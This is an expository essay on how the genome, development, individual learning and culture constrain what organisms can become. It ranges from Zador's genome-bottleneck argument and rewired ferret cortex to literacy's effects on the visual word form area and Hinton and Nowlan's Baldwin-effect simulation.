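In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compared the size of the human genome with that of the brain wiring diagram it would have to specify. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the units of DNA. Each nucleotide is one of four kinds, so it carries at most two bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each. Specifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11) bits, or about 37.

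```
genome:       3 × 10^9 nucleotides × 2 bits  =  6 × 10^9 bits
connections:  10^14 synapses × 37 bits       =  3.7 × 10^15 bits
ratio:        about 600,000
```

Zador gives the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his own figures imply. Ignoring the order in which each neuron's targets are listed would save about a quarter of the bits, but the diagram would still be more than 400,000 times too large for the genome. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list would take under 60,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly 200 million its genome can hold.

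Zador concluded that in large brains the genome must encode rules for wiring. Short rules can specify enormous circuits. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, and the mammalian cortex may consist largely of one basic circuit repeated with small variations. A mutation therefore usually changes a rule, which alters many connections at once.

The calculation shows that the genome can't contain an arbitrary wiring diagram written out in full. It doesn't show how much of the finished wiring follows from the rules alone and how much depends on signals that arrive while the brain is growing. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. One of his examples is deer mice, whose burrows differ between closely related species. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

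### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

Experiments on ferrets, first reported in 1988 by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues Garraghty and Roe, show how much incoming signals can matter. Ferrets are born at an early stage of brain development, when axons from the eye are still forming their connections. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed some of the areas these axons normally reach. They also cut off input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays it to the auditory cortex. The auditory thalamus then received axons from the eye and passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

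The auditory cortex of these animals developed several features of visual cortex. It normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, but in the rewired ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of visual space. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found groups of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. Individual cells were about as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the map of preferred angles was less orderly. Long-range connections within the cortex were patchier than in normal auditory cortex but less patchy than in visual cortex.

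In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown to the normal hemisphere. When the light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. After the researchers removed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to lights there. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish striped patterns, though the stripes had to be coarser than a normal visual pathway requires.

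These results are strong evidence that genes alone do not make a region of cortex visual or auditory, but weaker evidence that cortex can become anything. Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring to begin with, so the rewired region may not have had to change much. The remaining differences also suggest that the region kept some of its original organisation.

### Two nervous systems in one life

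Metamorphosis takes one individual through a much larger change. A fruit fly spends its early life as a larva that crawls and eats. It then becomes a pupa inside a hard case and emerges as an adult that flies and courts. The adult has abilities that the larva lacks, so making a larva faster or larger would not produce an adult.

The fly keeps many of its larval neurons in its adult brain. Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) explain in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila* that most of the stem cells in the brain and thorax have made only 10 to 15 per cent of their neurons when the larva hatches. They make the rest later, and these new neurons stay immature until metamorphosis, when they join the surviving larval neurons. Some larval neurons keep much the same function in the adult, such as those that control backward movement.

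Truman and colleagues traced how the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment, changes between larva and adult. In the larva, input and output neurons divide it into 10 compartments. The input neurons usually signal reward or punishment, and the output neurons steer the animal towards a smell or away from it. The researchers followed 28 of the 32 types of neuron that define these compartments. Some died, some changed shape and joined the adult's 16 compartments, and others joined circuits outside the mushroom body, including one pair that became part of the adult's visual system. None of the larva's pairings between input and output neurons survived into the adult.

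This makes it hard to see how an adult could remember what it learned as a larva, yet several studies have reported such memories in flies, moths and beetles. Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*. They trained larvae to avoid a smell by pairing it with electric shocks or strong salt. After five spaced sessions, the larvae still remembered five hours later, but adults trained as larvae showed no sign of the memory. That was true even in flies with a genetic change that largely stopped the mushroom body's main neurons from cutting back their axons. The adults were slightly older than those in an earlier positive study, so they could have had a memory that faded within days of emergence. Beetles may also differ from flies, because more of the adult brain already exists in the larva.

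The two designs still have much in common. *The making of a maggot brain*, a commentary on this research, notes that both larva and adult use one region of the mushroom body to learn about reward and another to learn about punishment. It also describes a gene, *chinmo*, that organises the sequence from larva to pupa to adult together with two other genes. Metamorphosis is therefore a change between two specific designs that evolved. The animal's experience as a larva seems to play little part in it.

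### What limits development

Development starts from an inherited egg, which contains working machinery as well as DNA. Later steps in development depend on earlier ones. In many vertebrates, part of the growing brain has to touch a patch of skin on the head before that patch will form the lens of an eye. Without this contact, the lens may not form, and contact a month later would not produce one.

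Some changes are possible only for a limited period. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of young kittens and later recorded from the visual cortex. In their 1970 paper, they reported that closing an eye for a few days in the fourth or fifth week of life left few cells that responded to that eye. This sensitivity disappeared by about the end of the third month, and closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect on these cells. The mature cortex can still learn, but it reorganises itself in this way less easily.

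The animal also has to stay alive while it develops. A pupa can't feed or run away while its nervous system changes, but it survives on stored food inside its case. A womb or an egg protects an embryo in a similar way. This protection allows intermediate designs that would quickly be fatal in the open.

### Waddington's landscape

The British biologist Conrad Waddington drew these limits as a landscape in *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957). A ball, representing a cell or a patch of embryo, sits at the top of a slope that divides into more and more valleys on the way down. The ends of the valleys represent finished tissues. After a small disturbance, the steep sides return the ball to the valley floor. This illustrates what Waddington called canalisation, the tendency of embryos to develop in much the same way despite variations in temperature or genes. A large disturbance at a fork may send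 the ball into another valley, but the same disturbance further down has little effect.

A second drawing shows the landscape from below, held in shape by ropes tied to pegs. The pegs represent genes and the ropes represent their chemical effects. A mutation can therefore alter several valleys at once, or reshape a valley without changing where it leads. Waddington also used the picture to help explain genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first needed an unusual environment comes to develop without it. The two-gene model above is a small version of the landscape, and its single valley divides as a rises past 2.

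Experimenters can make cells go back uphill, although the picture suggests they can only go down. In the early 1960s, John Gurdon put nuclei from the gut cells of tadpoles into frog eggs whose own nuclei he had destroyed, and a few of the eggs grew into frogs. In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned a small fraction of them into cells much like those of an early embryo. The valley walls are real barriers under normal conditions, but experimenters can get cells over them by making changes that don't normally occur.

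The landscape picture also suggests that the slopes are fixed before the ball moves, whereas embryonic cells signal to one another and so keep changing their neighbours' slopes. Some gene networks don't fit the picture because they cycle. As the segments of a mouse's future backbone form, a set of genes switches on and off about every two hours, but a ball that always rolls downhill can't keep returning to the same place. The picture works best for a single cell settling into one of a few stable states, and much less well for the wiring of a brain.

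### Frog and human cells outside their usual bodies

A frog's egg does not seem able to develop into a giraffe in any surroundings, but cells separated from a frog embryo can form something other than a frog. In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), from the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory, described removing future skin tissue from frog embryos and leaving it in a dish. The pieces rounded into clusters and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that normally move fluid across a tadpole's skin but here drove the clusters through the water. The clusters, which the researchers called xenobots, had the genome of an ordinary frog, and the researchers reported that they could close large wounds.

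Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard (2021) then put xenobots among loose frog cells. The moving xenobots pushed the cells into piles, some of which became new swimming clusters. Gumuskaya and colleagues (2023) grew similar bodies, which they called anthrobots, from single cells taken from adult human airways. Groups of anthrobots placed on a scratch in a layer of human neurons promoted neuron growth across the gap. The group later found that thousands of genes were active at different levels in anthrobots than in the cells they came from.

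Fotowat and colleagues went further in *Engineered living systems with self-organizing neural networks*, first released in 2025. They put cells that develop into neurons inside xenobots. The neurons grew fibres through the xenobots and became electrically active. These "neurobots" had a different shape from ordinary xenobots, moved in more complex ways and responded differently to a drug that acts on neurons. Genes involved in vision were also more active, although this does not mean that eyes were forming. The researchers have not yet shown that the neurons control movement in a way that helps the neurobot.

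Levin takes such bodies as evidence that cells can build working forms that selection never specifically shaped. That seems right for the bodies as wholes, since no population of xenobots has bred and competed. But selection did shape their parts, including the cilia and the skin's ability to heal, so the forms are less new in their parts than as whole bodies. Embryologists had also known for decades that this piece of a frog embryo rounds up and grows cilia when isolated, and other laboratories had grown airway tissue with its cilia on the outside.

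The claim that xenobots replicate needs similar care. The researchers supply the loose cells, the process stops after a few rounds, and the new clusters don't inherit useful variations from the old ones. This is a kind of copying, but it allows very little natural selection. The experiments still matter for understanding which bodies development can reach, because they show that a frog's genome can produce viable, moving bodies that are not stages in a frog's life. Nobody could have identified these bodies by watching tadpoles grow.

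### Architectures that build themselves

Ordinary development may also use what an animal has learned. In *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems*, Sloman and his long-term collaborator Jackie Chappell, a biologist at Birmingham, proposed an architecture that grows itself, partly through play and exploration. They contrasted it with systems that make only minor adjustments within a fixed architecture. "Altricial" animals, such as crows and humans, are born helpless.

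The proposal distinguishes two sorts of ability. Pre-configured abilities, such as a newborn mammal's sucking, are largely specified by the genome and ready at or soon after birth. Meta-configured abilities grow out of earlier learning. In *How to build an information gathering and processing system*, Chappell, Demery and colleagues (2012) describe a trade-off in which pre-configured abilities appear quickly but vary less, while meta-configured ones can suit a new environment better but take time to develop. That delay is dangerous if the animal needs the ability early, for example to escape predators. Young New Caledonian crows handle objects in fixed patterns that look like early versions of tool use, but they can take several years to use tools as well as adults do.

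Sloman (2020), in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, suggested that genes that become active later might give a layer a general pattern with gaps, and that information the child had already picked up would fill them. The completed layer would then affect what the child could learn next.

This would greatly increase the number of designs one genome can reach. Suppose development has three such layers and the environment can fill each layer's gap in four ways. One genome can then lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 adult designs. If an earlier generation invents something that gives the first layer a fifth option, the total rises to 80 without any genetic change. Children could then develop abilities that none of their ancestors had, because the ancestors never met the right input at the right age.

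Sloman's main example is the sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua created after new schools brought them together from the late 1970s. He argued that children normally create language too, but that this is hard to see because adults have already made most of the choices. *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) found that signers who joined the community later, as young children, broke events into separate signs more often than the first group, which had no earlier signers to learn from. This fits the idea that each layer builds on earlier input, and that age matters.

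It also fits a simpler account, in which a fixed set of learning mechanisms works on steadily richer examples. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to show that what a child has learned changes what later-acting genes build. Sloman called the physical mechanism an important unsolved problem and his own ideas "far too schematic".

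## Learning in one life and across a culture

Learning is change whose outcome depends on the content of experience, whereas development usually needs experience only to stay within a normal range. A child who grows up in Lisbon learns Portuguese but would have learned Japanese in Tokyo, because the result depends on details such as which words people say and what they are talking about. A tadpole also needs suitable surroundings, but it becomes a frog in any of them.

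One way to separate the effects of learning from those of growth is to hold the amount of experience constant and vary its content. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, with 48 English-speaking children of about five who could not yet read. They randomly assigned half to 30 hours of lessons on letters over two weeks and half to 30 hours on spoken language, with the same teachers and play breaks. Both groups aged by the same amount, so growth could not explain a difference between them. Only the letter group got better at naming letters, and part of the visual cortex changed differently in the two groups.

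In other cases, learning and development are hard to tell apart. The rewired ferrets' auditory cortex formed a map of visual space because visual signals reached it, and researchers could reasonably call that either one. Learning can also change a mind's architecture, and Sloman thought some people keep extending theirs for longer than others.

### Tuning a mechanism and adding one

Some learning only tunes a mechanism the learner already has. Sloman described an "alarm" system that monitors for emergencies and can interrupt everything else, making an animal freeze or flee. Because it has to be fast, it relies on crude pattern matching, so it reacts to some harmless things and misses some dangerous ones. Training can reduce both errors. A deer that learns to ignore tractors still has the same alarm with different settings. Tuning can reach any setting the mechanism allows, but it cannot add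 new ones.

Other learning adds a mechanism, such as a notation. A child who memorises 20 printed words as pictures can read only those 20. If she instead learns one sound for each of the 26 letters, and how to blend sounds, she can read all 2,205 consonant-vowel-consonant strings (21 × 5 × 21), though she will have seen very few of them. Yeatman and colleagues tested this ability by asking the children to pronounce made-up three-letter strings. Of the letter group and the spoken-language group, only the letter group improved.

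A new way of monitoring one's own thinking can have a similar effect. A child who counts the same toys in different orders keeps getting the same number. At first she may notice this only as a regularity. In Sloman's account, she can later reflect on what counting involves and realise that the order could not have made a difference. More counting would strengthen her expectation without giving her that insight. Once she can reflect in this way, she can also discover that two meshed gears must turn in opposite directions, without testing every pair. Sloman did not know what changes in a child's brain make this possible.

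The distinction between tuning and adding depends on the level of description. In the brain, both may consist of changes in the strength of synapses, so a researcher who examined one synapse could not tell them apart. A more useful test is whether the learner can now handle an open-ended range of new cases or only does an old task better.

### What limits a learner

Learners can't acquire what they have no way to represent. Suppose a man believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. Sloman pointed out that an observer who wants to understand him has to store "there are fairies in the garden" as the man's belief without believing it herself. An animal that could store information only as fact could watch him for years without learning why he behaves as he does.

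Adding new concepts relaxes this limit but makes the search harder. Suppose a child has 20 objects, some of which pull on each other for no visible reason. If she knows ten observable features, such as colour and weight, she has ten simple explanations to try. If she allows for one hidden property that each object may have or lack, there are 2^20 ways to assign it, or about a million. With two hidden properties, there are about a trillion. Sloman suggested that learners may need to monitor what they do and don't know, so that the gaps can guide which concepts they invent.

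Learners also notice some connections more readily than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click at each lick. Rats then made ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while rats given electric shocks instead avoided the light and click but not the flavour. This bias saves rats time in a world where food causes illness and noises don't, but it would badly hinder them if noises did.

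One lifetime also provides limited evidence. Suppose a valley floods at random, on average once a century, and a farmer must see three floods to learn which signs come before them. In 60 adult years, she has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one flood, but only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing three or more. Better reasoning would help her learn more from the floods she saw, but it wouldn't let her see more of them. In formal models of learnability, the number of examples limits which hypotheses a learner can tell apart.

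Existing knowledge can also hinder learning. The visual system initially treats mirror images as equivalent. This is useful for recognizing a cup whether its handle points left or right, but it is a disadvantage for a child who has to tell b from d. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that learning to read may affect only visual habits that conflict with it, such as this one. A large study of children discussed there found no effect on general tests of visual skill.

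### How the brain learns to read

Reading is a good test of what learning can achieve, because evolution had no time to produce a brain system for it. As Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it*, people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, or roughly 200 generations. By the earlier formula for the spread of a mutation, a variant that gave readers a 10 per cent advantage would take about 280 generations to spread through a million people. Until recently most people couldn't read, so few would have had that advantage.

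In *Inside the Letterbox*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2013) reports that readers of Japanese, Hebrew, English and Italian all rely on very similar brain networks. These include a small region low on the left side of the visual cortex, which researchers call the visual word form area.

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil to find out how literacy changes the brain (*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, 2010). Ten could not read, 22 had never been to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. The researchers could separate the effects of reading from those of schooling because they included adults who had learned late.

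In better readers, the word area responded more strongly to strings of letters. Reading skill accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in this response at the spot in each person's brain that reacted most to writing. The relationship also held among people who had never been to school. The response rose sharply between people who could not read and those who had learned as adults, then levelled off, so even modest reading skill seems to be enough to establish the response.

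Learning to read retuned part of these adults' visual cortex and gave them a new route from sight to language, connecting abilities they already had. During the scans, they followed short instructions to do a sum or press a button. Spoken instructions activated the regions for calculation and hand movement in every group. Written instructions did not activate these regions in people who could not read, but worked as well as speech in fluent readers. The word area also became active when readers had to decide whether a spoken word was real, even though they saw no text.

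Almost all of these changes appeared in people who had learned as adults, so they don't depend on a brief early period as the kitten's vision does. But late learners used a broader network on both sides of the brain, including regions that other researchers link to slow, effortful reading. Practice probably matters too. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* reports that the brain's early electrical response to words grew in 20 adults who took an intensive course, but not in 10 who took a less intensive one.

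People learn to read with this region partly because of what it could already do. Ventura lists three useful properties: it favours whatever is at the centre of gaze, it lies on a pathway that gets better at recognising a shape despite changes in its appearance, and it has fairly direct connections to language areas. Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, tested whether the look of the symbols also matters by teaching English readers an alphabet made of pictures of houses. Houses normally activate a different region most strongly, but the readers used the word area to learn the new alphabet. A symbol's use therefore seems to matter more than its appearance, at least for people who can already read.

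### Do words displace faces?

Dehaene's explanation, which he calls neuronal recycling, is that a cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for something similar, and the older function may suffer. The 2010 study provided some evidence of such a loss. At the centre of the word area, faces produced a weaker response in readers than in non-readers of similar social background. However, the brain's strongest responses to faces were just as strong in good readers, and the loss was in the surrounding cortex. The loss appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. This is weak evidence that reading caused the loss, because there were only ten non-readers and they differed from the readers in more than literacy.

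Later studies suggest that learning to read disrupts other visual areas of the brain less than earlier work implied. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned a large group of people ranging from non-readers to highly skilled readers. They found that learning to read had not shrunk or moved the areas that respond to faces, houses or tools. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, described the area that responds to words as "overlaid" on its neighbours.

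Comparisons between adults can't show what happened while they were learning. For *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. Responses to words emerged in cortex that had been only weakly specialised, with a slight preference for tools, while established responses to faces stayed largely stable. The researchers revised the recycling hypothesis to fit these findings. The sample was small, but the study could compare each child with his or her own earlier scans.

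The randomised trial by Yeatman and colleagues tested for a trade-off. If learning to read takes over brain territory used for faces, the children whose response to words grew most should have had the largest fall in their response to faces. In the letter group, the two responses tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.48), though this could be because some children were more alert at the second scan. Two weeks of lessons were also too short to produce a clear preference for words. The difference between the groups came mostly from a fall in the spoken-language group's response to words, which no theory had predicted.

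The best evidence for competition comes from a study, cited by Yeatman and colleagues, that followed schoolchildren over several years. Regions that respond to limbs shrank as regions that respond to words grew. Reading clearly reuses older visual circuits, but the evidence that this worsens anyone's vision is poor. Some studies even associate literacy with better recognition of faces and objects.

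Writing may also have adapted to the brain. Changizi, Zhang, Ye and Shimojo (2006), in *The Structures of Letters and Symbols throughout Human History Are Selected to Match Those Found in Objects in Natural Scenes*, compared how strokes meet in about a hundred writing systems with how edges meet in pictures of ordinary scenes. The arrangements common in scenes were also common in writing. Scribes and readers may have kept the shapes that were easy to recognise, so each child learned a script that earlier generations had already fitted to human vision.

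### Culture as a route

A culture can learn things that no individual can, as Sloman argued, partly because some learning takes longer than a lifetime. The farmer in the flooding valley, for example, has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least three floods herself, but if her village keeps records for 600 years, the chance that they cover at least three is about 94 per cent. She could in principle learn the signs on her own if she lived long enough. But someone living alone could never develop a currency or a system of voting, however long they lived, because these exist only when several people adjust to one another.

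Sloman suggested that an enduring society could be regarded as a self-modifying agent with a complex distributed architecture. Like such an agent, a society stores information in archives, detects some of its own errors through auditors and courts, and changes its future behaviour through laws and schools. It can continue after members leave or die. Building a passenger aircraft takes more knowledge than any one engineer has, so only the organisation as a whole has a design capable of building one.

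A society may have no single layer that monitors the rest. A closer model may be the security software that Sloman's student Catriona Kennedy built, in which several monitors watched the main program and one another, and each could repair a damaged monitor. Members of a society also have conflicting interests, so a change that one group regards as learning may be a loss for another. Sloman's suggestion helps in asking how a society stores and revises information, but it doesn't show that a society has goals of its own.

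### A language that nobody designed

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008), Kirby, Cornish and Smith studied cultural change by passing an "alien" language along a chain of ten participants. The language had labels for 27 pictures of moving shapes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The starting labels were made of random syllables. Each participant studied 14 labelled pictures and then had to label all 27, and the next participant learned from a sample of those answers. None of them knew that their answers would go to anyone else.

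In the first four chains, the language became easier to learn because it lost words, but this also made it less useful for telling things apart. In one chain, a single word came to cover everything that moved horizontally, whatever its shape or colour.

The researchers then ran four more chains. This time, when a participant used the same label for several pictures, the researchers removed the duplicates before training the next person. The languages again became easier to learn, but they kept more distinctions because their words were built from parts. In one chain, the start of a word came to indicate colour and its ending indicated movement, with "-ki" for horizontal, "-plo" for bouncing and "-pilu" for spiralling. The system developed without any participant setting out to invent it. Each tried to remember the labels they had learned and guessed the rest, and later participants found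 the more regular guesses easier to learn.

Regular word parts survive because learners are more likely to encounter them. Under the first procedure, an unrelated label has a 14/27 chance of being in any one participant's lessons, so its chance of being in all ten participants' lessons is about one in 700. A word part for "red" applies to nine pictures, and the chance that none of these appears among 14 chosen at random is only about one in 6,500.

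The participants already spoke languages built from parts, which may have made such guesses more likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how structure can accumulate than about how the first human language began. The researchers also removed the ambiguous labels themselves, whereas in ordinary life the pressure against ambiguity would have to come from confused listeners. In *Compression and Communication in the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith (2015) replaced the filter with pairs of people who had to communicate. Structure developed when each new pair learned from the last one, but not when the same two people kept communicating with each other, since they could remember their irregular labels.

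### When accumulation fails

These experiments suggest two conditions for a language to gain structure: new people must have to learn it, and something must penalise the loss of useful distinctions. A difficult skill also needs enough learners. Joseph Henrich (2004) modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. If a is how far the most common result falls short, b is how widely the results vary, and N is the number of learners, then

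```
change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.58 + ln N)
```

The logarithm appears because the best of many attempts improves slowly as the number of attempts rises. When a is five times b, skill accumulates only in groups of more than about 80 people. When a is seven times b, the threshold is about 600. A group below the threshold gradually loses the skill, even if its members are just as clever and try just as hard. Easier skills have lower thresholds, so a shrinking group should lose its most difficult skills first.

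Henrich used the model to explain why bone tools and signs of fishing disappear from the archaeological record of Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. Vaesen, Collard, Cosgrove and Roebroeks (2016) disputed this and similar cases in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, arguing that the archaeological evidence does not support a link between population size and cultural complexity and that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people copy. People may also give up a tool because they have found a better source of food. The model requires learners to recognise who is most skilled. With medicines or farming methods, where luck affects the result and the benefit may take years to appear, people can copy the wrong person for generations.

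## How development and learning change what evolution can reach

Whether a mutation spreads depends on how well the animals carrying it do after they have grown up and learned. Suppose a mutation slightly slows a frog's tongue. A frog that can't adjust its timing will miss more flies and leave fewer offspring, but if it can learn to strike a moment earlier, it may do almost as well as other frogs. The frog doesn't pass this learning on to its eggs, but learning has still reduced the harm the mutation does. Development can also soften a mutation's effects, as in the mice whose later brain growth partly made up for an excess of early cells.

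In 1896, the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each suggested that learning could guide evolution. For example, a new predator might arrive at a pond where only the frogs that learn to hide from it survive. Some of their descendants might carry mutations that help them learn this sooner, with fewer narrow escapes, and these frogs would leave more offspring. After many generations, frogs may hide from the predator without having to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Unlike the older theory that animals inherit what their parents acquired, it doesn't require information to pass from the frog's brain to its genes. It does require learning to have a disadvantage, such as the risk of being eaten before learning to hide, because otherwise a frog that hid by instinct would have no advantage over one that learned.

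### A simulation with twenty switches

The best-known demonstration is a computer simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987). Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections that work like switches. Only one setting of all 20 is useful, and an organism with 19 switches right does no better than one with none right. Each switch has its own gene, which comes in three versions. One fixes the switch correctly, one fixes it wrongly, and one leaves it open for the organism to set by trial and error.

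The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, as Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, explains, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half leave the switch open. In each trial, an organism sets all its open switches at random. It has up to 1,000 trials in its life and stops if it finds the useful setting. If i is the number of the successful trial, or 1,000 if no trial succeeds, then

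```
fitness = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000
```

An organism with all twenty switches right from birth has a fitness of 20, and one that never gets them all right has a fitness of 1. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherits nothing that either parent learned.

Open switches make the search much easier for an organism whose other switches are already correct:

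```
settings of twenty switches:               2^20 = 1,048,576
settings of ten open switches:             2^10 = 1,024
chance of success in 1,000 random trials:  1 − (1 − 1/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.62
```

An organism with ten correct switches and ten open ones has about a 62 per cent chance of success. Without learning, its ten correct genes would give it no advantage. In *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, Harvey (1993) calculated the average fitness of organisms with no wrong genes and various numbers of open switches.

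| Open switches | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

In a population that couldn't learn, every combination of genes except the perfect one would have a fitness of 1. Learning replaces this single spike with a gradual rise in fitness toward the perfect combination, so selection can favor combinations that are closer to it.

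The population still needs some luck to get onto the slope, because one wrong gene makes success impossible. Only about three organisms in 1,000 start with no wrong genes, and they have 13 open switches on average. Belew estimated that about two organisms would succeed in the first generation, but this must be too high. A thousand organisms make at most a million trials, and each trial by a randomly assembled organism has about one chance in a million of being right, so the expected number of successful organisms can't be much more than one. It is about 0.6. In Harvey's runs, successful organisms typically began to spread rapidly between generations 5 and 15.

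After that, selection acts quickly. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes have disappeared by about generation 20. By then the population has produced about 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible settings. But those organisms may have made up to 20 million trials, so learning has reduced the number of organisms needed, not the number of trials. Hinton and Nowlan considered this a large gain, since a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new animal.

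### When learning hides genetic differences

The open switches never disappeared completely. In the original simulation, about 45 per cent of genes still left the switch open at the end. The figure was about 30 per cent when Belew repeated it, and between 6 and 20 per cent in Harvey's 20 runs of 500 generations. Harvey could not explain why the original figure was so high, and suggested that Hinton and Nowlan might have drawn their graph by hand as a rough guide.

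Hinton and Nowlan's explanation was that an organism can set a few open switches in very few trials, so there is little pressure to replace them with correct genes. The table supports this. Going from ten open switches to nine raises fitness by 48 per cent, but going from one to none raises it by only 0.2 per cent. Belew expected the open switches to die out eventually, but Harvey showed that chance usually prevents this. Within about ten generations of the first success, half or more of the population's genes typically came from that one organism, including whichever switches it happened to have open. Genetic drift then left at least one switch open in every organism in 19 of the 20 runs. Without mutation, the correct gene for that switch could not reappear.

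Learning therefore speeds up evolution when it widens the proportional difference in offspring between two genetic variants, and slows evolution down when it narrows that difference. Suppose frogs with fast tongues have 25 per cent more offspring than frogs with slow ones, but only 3 per cent more once both have learned to time their strikes. In a population of a million, by the earlier formula, a successful fast-tongue mutation would take over in about 110 generations without learning and about 920 with it.

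Other behaviour can protect animals from selection. *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) discusses animals that avoid extreme temperatures by moving elsewhere. These animals experience little selection for tolerance of heat or cold.

Cooperation can have the same two effects. Houghton replaced learning with groups of four organisms. A group succeeded if, for each of the twenty switches, at least one member had the correct gene. The average number of correct genes per organism rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly. At 16, a random group already has about a 97 per cent chance of success, so another correct gene makes little difference. When Houghton also favoured individuals that had all twenty correct genes themselves, the average rose quickly to 20.

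### How far the result generalises

Hinton and Nowlan reported that populations without learning never solved the problem. They thought mating would break up a perfect set of genes even if one arose, but Santos and his colleagues showed that a perfect organism can expect about two perfect children. If the perfect parent contributes all but the last gene, its partner has to supply only one correct gene, which has a one-in-two chance. If it contributes all but the last two, the chance is one in four, and so on. On average over the 19 places where the genes can divide, about one child in 19 is perfect, and a perfect organism's high fitness gives it about 40 matings.

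In simulations by Santos and colleagues, 14 of 100 populations of 1,000 organisms evolved the perfect set within 150 generations without learning. Populations of about 10,000 almost always succeeded eventually, and populations of 100,000 took 28 generations on average, about as fast as Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 learners. Santos and colleagues concluded that learning was unnecessary even for this problem, which Hinton and Nowlan had chosen to be extremely hard for evolution.

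This refutes the claim that only learners can find the answer, but much of the original argument still holds. 100,000 non-learners did about as well as 1,000 learners with up to a million trials per generation, so each extra organism helped about as much as ten trials. Learning still takes fewer resources if a trial uses less than a tenth of what it takes to raise another animal, which is probably true of most trials that most animals make. Many species also could not sustain a population a hundred times larger.

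The result also depends on the number of switches and trials. With 30 switches and the same 1,000 trials, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations, because half of the switches would be open at the start, giving 32,768 settings to try. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also have to recognise the right setting when they find it, and each of their genes controls exactly one connection. But random guessing is a very poor way to learn, and a better method should strengthen the effect. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, found that learning and evolution together produced more successful simulated populations than either did alone.

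Whether the Baldwin effect matters in nature depends largely on how often useful traits have no useful intermediates. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think most traits can evolve through small, useful steps anyway. In 2015, Santos and his colleagues knew of no clear case in a wild population. One candidate was a population of dark-eyed juncos, a small North American bird, that had settled on the coast of California and changed its breeding season. The birds' flexibility may well have helped them survive there, but nobody had shown that the change in breeding season later became genetic.

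### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

There is laboratory evidence for genetic assimilation, the closely related process in which a trait that first needed an unusual environment comes to develop without it. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) tested this on fruit flies from a wild-caught strain. In normal conditions, all the flies had a small vein across the back part of the wing. When Waddington kept young pupae at 40 °C for four hours, about 34 per cent became adults with this vein broken or missing.

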